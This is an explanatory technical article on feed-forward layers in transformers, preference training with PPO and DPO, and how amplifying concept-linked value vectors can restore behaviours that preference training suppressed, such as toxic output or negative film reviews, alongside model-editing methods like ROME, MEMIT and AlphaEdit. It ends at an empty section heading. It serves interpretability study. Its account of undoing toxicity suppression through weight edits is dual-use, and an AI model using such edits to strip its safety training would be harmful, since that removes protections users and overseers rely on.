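# Restoring a behaviour suppressed by reinforcement learning by amplifying feed-forward value vectors: how it works and how fragile it is

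## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Amplifying value vectors is a way to restore a behaviour that training has suppressed in a language model. It comes from interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a large body of text, and most then add preference training, which steers it towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Preference training can remove an unwanted behaviour from the output while barely changing the weights that produce it. Researchers have located such weights, multiplied their contribution and seen the behaviour return. In the clearest example, preference training had taught GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and amplifying the weights made its reviews more negative again.

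Restoring the behaviour by changing the chosen weights does not show whether those weights account for the suppression. Answering that question requires knowing what the weights do. They belong to the model's feed-forward layers, which the researchers running these experiments describe as key-value memories.

### A layer as a sum over neurons

GPT-2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which is a stack of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The model turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium, the version with 24 blocks). Each layer then computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, call this running vector the residual stream. Attention layers carry information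 from one position to another. A feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP layer, works on each position separately. Because every layer only adds, the final vector at a position is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the layers' contributions, so one can examine what each contribution did.

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, yet they had drawn much less study than attention when Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of them. In its classic form the layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Matrix multiplication comes apart row by row, and the layer then becomes a sum over its neurons, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 in each layer:

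$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, its row of the first matrix. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so it comes out large when $x$ points in much the same direction as the key. The activation function $\sigma$ turns that number into the neuron's coefficient $m_i$. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, its row of the second matrix, scaled by the coefficient. (The equation leaves out small constant terms, the biases, as the papers mostly do.)

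Keys and values are weights, so they stay fixed once training ends, and only the coefficient varies with the text. The coefficient depends on $x$ as well as the key, and $x$ depends on every earlier layer, so training can silence a neuron without changing its key or value.

The word "memory" comes from an older design, the neural memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a weighted mix of stored values. Geva and colleagues found that its formula differs from that of a feed-forward layer only in passing the dot products of the input and the keys through a softmax. This function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so one key's weight can increase only if others decrease. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, and hundreds of its neurons can be active at once.

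Whether a coefficient can be negative depends on the activation function. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron either adds its value vector or does nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) gives as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The result is almost $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and between about −0.17 and 0 when $z$ is negative.

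### The effect on a token's score

To choose the next token, the model compares the final state of the residual stream with an embedding $e_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. The dot product $e_w \cdot x$ is the score of $w$, and a softmax over all the scores yields the probabilities. Suppose now that one neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream and nothing else changes. The score of $w$ becomes

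$$e_w \cdot (x + m_i v_i) = e_w \cdot x + m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

so the neuron has raised the score by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, or lowered it if that product is negative. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, adding to a score multiplies the token's weight in the distribution by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, before the rescaling that makes all the probabilities add up to one.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this derivation to split the effect into two factors. The first, $e_w \cdot v_i$, depends only on the weights and the token. The second, $m_i$, depends on the text and is the same for every token. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the first factor for the whole vocabulary, without any input text, and sort the tokens by it. This is called vocabulary projection,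 and the tokens at the top of the list are those that the value vector promotes whenever its coefficient $m_i$ is positive.

For a neuron with $k \cdot x = 1.5$, $\Phi(1.5)$ is about 0.933, so GELU gives a coefficient of about 1.40. If $e_w \cdot v = 0.8$ for a certain token, the token's score rises by 1.40 × 0.8, or about 1.12. Its odds against a token for which $e_w \cdot v = 0$ then grow by a factor of $\exp(1.12)$, or about 3.1. Doubling the coefficient would raise the score by 2.24 and multiply the odds by about nine, which is why amplifying by a modest factor can have a large effect. With $k \cdot x = -1.5$, the coefficient is only −0.10, and the odds fall by about 8 per cent. A neuron in a GELU layer can therefore add a large multiple of its value vector but subtract only a small one.

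The arithmetic leaves out layer normalisation and the effects of later layers. Before GPT-2 compares the stream with the embeddings, it applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the whole vector, so a rise of 1.12 in the example may not be a rise of 1.12 in the model's actual scores. To check how much this affects the ranking of tokens, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector of GPT-2 with and without normalisation. On average, 64.5 per cent of the top 30 tokens were the same, compared with about zero for random vectors. This supports using projection to find out what a value vector promotes, but it is not evidence about the size of the effect. Later layers also take the altered stream as their input, and their neurons may strengthen the change or cancel it. The formula therefore gives only a neuron's direct effect, and measuring its total effect requires running the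 model.

### What the keys and values hold

Any two-matrix layer can be written as such a sum, even one with random weights, so the equation alone does not show that keys or values correspond to anything a person would recognise. To test the keys, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs" for the sentence "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

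The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the stretches of text. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer had its highest coefficients on text that ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the stretches for a key tended to share a subject rather than wording, such as television programmes for one key in layer 16. A check that needed no human judgement deleted single tokens from the stretches for a larger sample of 1,600 keys. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first, but its effect shrank in the upper layers, as one would expect if those keys depend less on the exact final word.

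The result is solid within its limits, but only one annotator judged each key. The 25 strongest inputs out of about a hundred million are also little evidence of what produces a moderate coefficient, which is one reason for later doubts about what single neurons mean.

For the values, the same researchers projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the stretch of text on which the neuron's key had its highest coefficient. If a neuron stores a rule of the kind "after this pattern, expect that word", the two should agree. In layers 1 to 10 they almost never did. From layer 11 the agreement rose, to as much as 3.5 per cent of neurons, thousands of times the 0.0004 per cent for a token picked at random. Even in these upper layers, the top token for the great majority of neurons differed from the one that followed the text.

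Some neurons fit the rule very well. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values whose projections put the most probability on a single token, nearly all of them in the upper six layers. For 46 of them, that token came next after at least one of the 50 stretches of text that most strongly activated the matching key. One value vector in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" came next in 92 per cent of the 50 stretches. Geva and colleagues suggest that the match is poor in lower layers because early layers may not use the same coordinates as the output embeddings, though they did not test this. If so, projecting those layers' values onto the vocabulary would give a distorted reading.

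A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. On 4,000 passages that were not in the model's training data, between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer had a coefficient above zero. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output differed from the top token of every value vector in the layer. When one neuron did match the layer, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". A behaviour is therefore likely to depend on many neurons.

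The 2022 paper described a value vector as promoting a group of related words, instead of a particular next word as in the earlier account. Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, 280 in total, and asked annotators to find patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes relative pronouns. This time the researchers also compared the results with random vectors of the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model, annotators assigned 55.1 per cent of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The gap was widest for concepts based on meaning rather than grammar, which accounted for 24.9 per cent of GPT-2's top tokens and 4 per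 cent of those from random vectors.

The random baseline matters because people who look for patterns in a list of 30 words will find some. Even so, more than 60 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's lists fitted no concept. According to the paper, its figures are probably underestimates, since annotators saw tokens without context and many were fragments or obscure words. That may be right, but it is equally possible that many value vectors have no single subject. The paper also acknowledges that combinations of vectors could carry meanings that single ones lack. However, summing the vectors before projecting them did not make concepts easier to identify. When annotators saw projections of a whole layer's output, the share of GPT-2's tokens that fitted a concept fell to 11.8 per cent, excluding stopwords and punctuation.

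The researchers also tested whether the additions change the outcome by promoting the eventual winner or by pushing down its rivals. In each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons with the largest additions, measured as the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector, and examined their effect on a token that rose to the top of the ranking and stayed there. On average, the strongest push in its favour added 8.5 points to its score and the strongest push against it subtracted 4.9, with a mean effect of 1.3. For a token that lost first place the mean was 0.1, so it fell because other tokens overtook it, not because the large neurons drove it down. The last two layers are an exception, with strong negative contributions. Elsewhere the model seems to reach its prediction chiefly by promotion, which gives some reason to expect that a stronger promoting vector will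 bring its tokens back. It also matters that the additions are spread across many neurons, with the ten largest typically making up about 5 per cent of a layer's total by the same measure of size.

Later researchers combined the key-value view with concept probes, which are simple classifiers that provide a direction for a concept such as "toxic" or "negative". They used these directions to find the concept's value vectors and then edited them.

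### Gated layers

Models after GPT-2 mostly use a different feed-forward layer. In 2020, Shazeer tested versions in which a second set of input weights produces numbers that multiply the activation function's outputs one by one. The layer then has three matrices, which programmers usually call the gate, up and down projections, as does *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). He cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same. After full pre-training, the gated versions predicted missing text slightly better. The variant called SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. *Is SwiGLU's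 Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU.

The key-value sum survives the change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the gated layer as the same $\sum_i m_i v_i$ with a new coefficient:

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron now has two input vectors, $k_i$ and $w_i$, and still has one value vector. The fixed factor $e_w \cdot v_i$ keeps its meaning, and so does vocabulary projection. (The $w$ in $e_w$ stands for a token and has nothing to do with the vector $w_i$.)

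The coefficient's sign now also depends on the second factor, $w_i \cdot x$, which passes through no activation function and can be any number, positive or negative. Take $k \cdot x = 1.5$ again, in a layer that uses SiLU, an activation similar to GELU. SiLU gives about 1.23, so if $w \cdot x = -2$, the coefficient is −2.45. With the same fixed factor of 0.8, the token's score falls by 1.96, and its odds against an unaffected token drop to about a seventh of what they were. A neuron whose value vector promotes a group of words in one context can therefore suppress the same words just as strongly in another.

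Yang and colleagues counted how many neurons had a negative coefficient on average over a set of test prompts, in four models before preference training:

| Model | Feed-forward layers | Neurons per layer | Activation | Gated | Share with negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | GELU | no | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14,336 | SiLU | yes | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 9,216 | GELU (approximate) | yes | 50% |
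| Mistral-7B | 32 | 14,336 | SiLU | yes | 50% |

They attribute the negative coefficients to smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. That explains the many tiny negative values in GPT-2. It cannot fully explain the other three models, because neither function goes far below zero by itself, so their large negative coefficients must come from the second factor. Multiplying a value vector's coefficient by ten to amplify it therefore promotes the vector's tokens only if the coefficient was already positive.

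### Preference training

Preference training causes the suppression that amplification is meant to reverse. The usual version starts with a language model that has already learned the task from examples, such as film reviews. People compare pairs of its answers, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. A ready-made scorer can replace both the comparisons and the reward model. For film reviews, this can be a classifier that rates how positive a text is. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high reward.

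Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for that last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, with tests on simulated robots and video games. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse than expected the outcome was for each token, a quantity known as the advantage. The expectation comes from what *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a learned "value function", which is unrelated to value vectors. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. PPO's own contribution is a limit on the size of each update. It divides a token's new probability by its probability before the update. Once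 that ratio has moved more than a set margin, typically 20 per cent, in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. With this limit, known as clipping, the average score in the robot tests was 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Without any limit it was −0.39, because training made performance on one task much worse.

Clipping limits how far the model moves in each step, but not how far it can move over many steps. To limit the total change, developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the model in training, $\pi$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,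 a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from the reward for each answer $y$. If a review is 20 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the logarithm is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the model from collapsing into repeating a few high-scoring answers. It applies to output probabilities and does not directly limit the weights.

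Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solved for the reward, this becomes $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model. Writing $h(y)$ for the first term, the loss on a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

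$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(h(y_l) - h(y_w))\bigr)$$

At the start, the model equals its reference, so both terms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one, and it gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. The answers can come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint remains implicitly, through the reference model. In one of the first tests, GPT-2-large completed the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined which completions counted as preferred. In a comparison by DPO's inventors, DPO achieved more positive reviews than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier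 itself as its reward.

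## Finding and changing the value vectors of a concept

GPT-2 medium has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 value vectors, too many to read one by one. To find the ones that promote a concept, researchers train a probe for it on labelled text, rank every value vector by how closely its direction matches the probe's, and read the tokens that the top vectors promote. Lee and colleagues did this for toxic language, and Anand and Getzen (2024) followed the same steps for negative film reviews in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*

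### From a probe to a list of neurons

A concept probe is a linear classifier that takes the dot product of the residual stream with a weight vector $u$ and turns the result into a probability that the text shows the concept. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on 561,808 comments labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic", keeping a tenth for validation. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens. The probe classified 94 per cent of the validation comments correctly. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, though, because if only a tenth of the comments were toxic, a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Anand and Getzen averaged the last layer in the same way for texts from a set of 50,000 IMDb reviews, each positive or negative.

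The vector $u$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so moving the stream along $u$ is the shortest way to change the probe's classification. This is why $u$ is treated as the direction of the concept. Doing so assumes that the model represents the concept as a single direction, and that the probe found this direction rather than something correlated with the concept. For example, if horror films get worse reviews than documentaries, a probe for negative reviews may partly detect horror.

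The next step ranks the value vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_i, u) = \frac{v_i \cdot u}{|v_i|\,|u|}$$

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths removes any advantage for long vectors, so a value vector that can barely move the stream may rank above one that moves it a lot. The result also does not depend on the coefficient, so a highly ranked neuron may hardly ever be active on the texts of interest.

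Researchers also have to choose a layer for the probe. Both teams used the last layer but ranked value vectors from every layer. The residual stream partly justifies this, since whatever a neuron adds in layer 7 is still one term of the sum in layer 24. But the comparison assumes that a direction has the same meaning throughout the model, which is doubtful for the early layers, where vocabulary projection also works poorly.

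Averaging over tokens makes the probe score passages that show the concept throughout higher than those that show it in a single word. Because the probe is linear, the score of the average equals the average of the scores, so one word that scores 10 among 19 neutral tokens raises the passage's score by only 0.5. The probe is also trained to recognise the concept in existing text, whereas a value vector promotes the words that come next, so a direction that marks a passage as hostile does not necessarily make the next word hostile.

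The method also requires choosing how many vectors to keep. Lee and colleagues kept 128, or 0.13 per cent of the total, and got similar results with other numbers. Yang and colleagues kept 256 and also tried a smaller set whose tokens were easy to interpret. Any ranking has a top 128, even if no value vector is related to the concept. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random vector has a standard deviation of about 0.031 (1/√1,024). Among 98,304 random vectors, 128 would have a cosine above roughly 0.09 by chance, and the highest would be about 0.13. These are only rough baselines because real value vectors are not random, but they suggest that a cosine of 0.1 is weak evidence that a vector is related to the concept.

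Reading the projected tokens is the main safeguard. Lee and colleagues' vectors include one in layer 12 that promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and one in layer 16 that promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". The vectors in Anand and Getzen's list lie in layers 6 to 9, and most of the negative vectors they found were in the second half of their model. One vector in the list promotes "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless", which suit a negative review. Another promotes "negligible", "diminished" and "fewer", but these words describe small amounts, and promoting them more strongly would not obviously make a review more negative.

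Lee and colleagues then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to look for directions that their 128 vectors share. SVD finds the direction along which a set of vectors extends furthest, then the next furthest at right angles to it, and so on. The leading direction promotes mostly insults and swear words, and the next one sexual vocabulary. So the single probe for "toxic" had merged at least two things that the model represents separately.

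Selecting only the top-ranked vectors also misses those that point away from the concept. This matters little in GPT-2, because GELU never gives a large negative coefficient. In a gated layer, a neuron with a cosine of −0.3 and a large negative coefficient pushes the residual stream towards the concept, as if both were positive, but appears at the bottom of the list.

### Changing a direction, a coefficient or a key

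Once researchers have a direction or a list of neurons, they can intervene in several ways. Write $a$ for the list of all the coefficients in a layer, and $W$ for the layer's second weight matrix, arranged so that each column is one value vector. The layer's output, the sum of $m_i v_i$ over all neurons, is then simply $Wa$. The interventions change the residual stream by the following amounts:

| Operation | Immediate change to the residual stream |
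|---|---|
| Subtract a direction $u$ | $-\alpha u$ |
| Multiply a neuron's coefficient by $c$ | $(c-1)\,\sigma(k \cdot x)\,v$ |
| Multiply a neuron's key vector by $c$ | $\bigl(\sigma(c\,k \cdot x) - \sigma(k \cdot x)\bigr)\,v$ |
| Add a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ | $\Delta a$ |

Subtraction is the least selective of these, because it lowers the score of token $w$ by $\alpha\,(e_w \cdot u)$ in every context, even where the concept is absent. Adding the direction raises the score by the same amount. Lee and colleagues used subtraction to check that their directions were related to toxic output. They gave the original GPT-2 medium 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic output, subtracted one direction from the last layer and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. They set $\alpha$ so that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by about as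 much as it does under DPO.

Subtracting the probe's direction at every position lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting the leading SVD direction lowered it to 0.268, and subtracting a single value vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6 in all four cases. The directions clearly affect the behaviour, but subtracting a vector differs from switching its neuron off, so the figures don't measure how much toxic output the neuron normally causes.

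Multiplying a coefficient respects the model's own sense of when a neuron is relevant, since the size of the change depends on how active the neuron already is. Multiplying the key sounds like the same thing, and with ReLU it is, because scaling the input of ReLU by a positive number scales its output by that number. GELU doesn't have this property. For $z = k \cdot x$, the ratio between the two results is

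$$\frac{\sigma(cz)}{c\,\sigma(z)} = \frac{cz\,\Phi(cz)}{cz\,\Phi(z)} = \frac{\Phi(cz)}{\Phi(z)}$$

When $z$ is positive and $c$ is greater than one, the ratio lies between 1 and 2, so a larger key gives somewhat more than a larger coefficient. When $z$ is negative, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 and falls quickly towards 0. With a factor of ten, the coefficients come out as follows:

| $k \cdot x$ | Original coefficient | Coefficient × 10 | Key × 10 |
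|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.10 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | −1.54 | 0.00 |
| −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 14.00 | 15.00 |

At $k \cdot x = 0.5$, multiplying either the coefficient or the key pushes strongly towards the concept. At −0.5, multiplying the coefficient changes it from a negligible −0.15 to −1.54, which pushes away from the concept, while multiplying the key brings the coefficient close to zero. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium's neurons have a negative coefficient most of the time on prompts that tend to produce toxic output. A neuron's occasional positive activations may still dominate the output where they occur, but the negative coefficients are a good reason to multiply the key when amplifying a concept.

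Unfortunately, Anand and Getzen's paper doesn't make clear which operation they used. They first propose scaling up the coefficients, then describe the experiment as scaling "the key values" of the negative vectors by ten, which could mean either operation. This scaling made the model's reviews more negative again.

Lee and colleagues multiplied key vectors, and they explain the effect by arguing that a longer key enlarges a neuron's activation region, which they define as the set of inputs for which $\sigma(k \cdot x)$ is positive. Their definition doesn't support this. The following derivation is an addition to the published account. GELU is positive exactly when its input is positive, so the region consists of all $x$ with $k \cdot x > 0$. Multiplying the key by ten changes the condition to $10\,k \cdot x > 0$, which the same inputs satisfy. The region therefore stays the same, and only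 the coefficients inside it grow.

Each neuron in GPT-2 also adds a constant bias $b$ to the dot product, which the definition omits. With the bias, the condition is $k \cdot x > -b$. Multiplying the key by ten without changing the bias makes it $10\,k \cdot x + b > 0$, or $k \cdot x > -b/10$. If $b = -1$, the threshold drops from 1 to 0.1 and the region grows, but if $b = 1$, the threshold rises from −1 to −0.1 and the region shrinks. Whether Lee and colleagues' explanation holds for a given neuron therefore depends on the sign of its bias.

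The explanation holds if "the region" is read more loosely, as the inputs on which a neuron is strongly active, because a longer key always enlarges that region. Without a bias, the coefficient reaches 1 when $k \cdot x$ is about 1.14, where $k$ is the original key. Making the key ten times as long lowers this threshold to about 0.114. Inputs that activated the neuron only weakly then activate it strongly, including inputs that have little to do with the concept.

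This limits what amplification can restore. Suppose preference training shifts the stream so that $k \cdot x$ falls from 1.5 to 0.3 on some prompt. The coefficient drops from 1.40 to 0.19. Multiplying the coefficient by ten gives 1.85, and multiplying the key by ten gives 3.00, so either operation more than makes up for the loss. If $k \cdot x$ falls to −0.3 instead, the coefficient is −0.11. Multiplying it by ten gives −1.15, and multiplying the key by ten gives almost zero. Neither operation restores the neuron's original contribution, although adding its value vector directly to the stream still would. If amplification restores a behaviour, then some of the amplified neurons probably remained active after training, at least on some inputs.

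Gated layers differ because their second factor, $w \cdot x$, can be negative. In the earlier example, with $k \cdot x = 1.5$ and $w \cdot x = -2$, the coefficient is −2.45. Multiplying the coefficient by ten gives −24.5, and multiplying $k$ by ten gives −30, so lengthening the key does not protect against a push in the wrong direction here. Multiplying both input vectors by ten gives −300, more than a hundred times the original value.

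### Edits written into the weights

Multiplying a value vector's coefficient by ten has the same effect as making the vector ten times as long, since $(10m)v = m(10v)$. Amplification can therefore be made permanent by scaling one column of $W$ and leaving the others unchanged. Model editing methods change the same matrix to correct single facts. Unlike amplification, they set an exact target for the layer's output and control the damage to other inputs.

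In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), using the example of changing the Space Needle's city from Seattle to Paris. They first looked for the layers whose activations matter most for recalling facts, then edited one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. The layers that matter most for recall may or may not be the best ones to edit.

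The edit needs a vector that identifies the subject to the layer. To get it, Meng and colleagues ran the model on 50 short texts with random openings, each ending in "Space Needle", and averaged each of the chosen layer's coefficients at the last token of the name. They call the resulting vector a key, $k_*$. It has one entry for every neuron in the layer, which would be 4,096 entries in GPT-2 medium. The paper notes that this differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron has its own key vector. To avoid confusion, this section calls the averaged vector $a_*$.

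The edit also needs a new output $v_*$, again for the layer as a whole. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty on changes to the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" discourages it from forgetting what kind of thing the Space Needle is. ROME then changes the weights to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}a_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W a_*}{(C^{-1}a_*)^{\top}a_*}$$

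The matrix $C$ records how strongly the coefficients are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new weights by $a_*$ confirms that the layer now returns the desired output:

$$\hat W a_* = W a_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}a_*)^{\top}a_* = W a_* + (v_* - W a_*) = v_*$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. Lengthening a single value vector is also a rank-one change, but it changes only one column, while ROME spreads its change over all the columns in a way that depends on $C^{-1}$.

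In a toy layer with two neurons and one output, let $W = (1, 1)$ and $a_* = (1, 1)$, so the output is 2, and let the target be 7. Suppose ordinary text uses the first neuron more, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}a_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $\Lambda = 5/1.25 = 4$, so the update adds (1, 4). The new weights (2, 5) return 7. Most of the change goes to the neuron that ordinary text uses less, which limits side effects. On a standard set of 10,000 question-answering records, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time after ROME edits, compared with 22.2 per cent before.

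ROME inserts one association at a time, and repeating it thousands of times ruins the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert a large batch at once. They put the activation vectors for all the new facts side by side in a matrix $A$, and the gaps between the desired and current outputs in a matrix $R$. The update is

$$\Delta = R A^{\top}(C_0 + A A^{\top})^{-1}$$

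where $C_0$ is the Wikipedia statistic multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much old associations count against new ones. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both methods try to preserve old outputs while storing new ones, and the main difference is that ROME insists on the new output exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error.

A MEMIT update to a single layer moves that layer's output only part of the way to the new value. For one fact, the update closes a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the gap between the old and new values, where $q = a_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}a_*$. In the toy layer, if $C_0$ equals $C$, $q$ is 1.25, so the update closes 56 per cent of the gap and raises the output from 2 to 4.78 instead of 7.

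MEMIT makes up for this by editing several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It first computes what the residual stream should be after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies all of the rest. It runs the model again after each edit because the edit changes the inputs of the layers above. Meng and colleagues spread the change because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer in 96.7 per cent of cases and ROME in 21.0 per cent. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 per cent before the edits, 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME.

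MEMIT trades old associations against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead forbid any change that affects a chosen set of old ones. They collect the activation vectors of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that none of these vectors use, which make up the null space. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything outside it from the update, so that

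$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

If the preserved facts used only the first neuron of the toy layer, AlphaEdit would leave that neuron's weight unchanged and make the whole edit through the second neuron's weight.

The guarantee is exact in theory but only approximate in practice, because a real model has almost no directions that the old facts never use. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old facts use it, is at most 0.01. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit produced the new fact in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. Its score for leaving other facts alone fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9 per cent, though this was still higher than MEMIT's 51.6 per cent.

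*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which edits a model without assuming where it stores a fact. MEND starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on one corrected answer would move the weights. Applying the gradient directly tends to overfit, so the model learns to answer that exact question but gets worse at others. MEND instead passes the gradient through small auxiliary networks trained to turn it into a better update.

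For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is again the product of two vectors, the matrix's input and the error at its output. The auxiliary networks transform only these two vectors, so for a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns they process 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Training penalises the networks when a practice edit fails on a rephrased version of the question or changes the model's predictions on an unrelated text. MEND can edit the first matrix of a feed-forward layer as well as the second, so unlike ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it can change key vectors. However, it works poorly when many edits are made. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the desired answer 19.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.4 per cent without any edit.

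None of these scores measures how long an edit lasts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that later fine-tuning often undoes edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. The methods also don't transfer directly to a behaviour such as writing negative reviews, which has no single subject to look up and no single correct answer.

### Projecting a concept out of the weights

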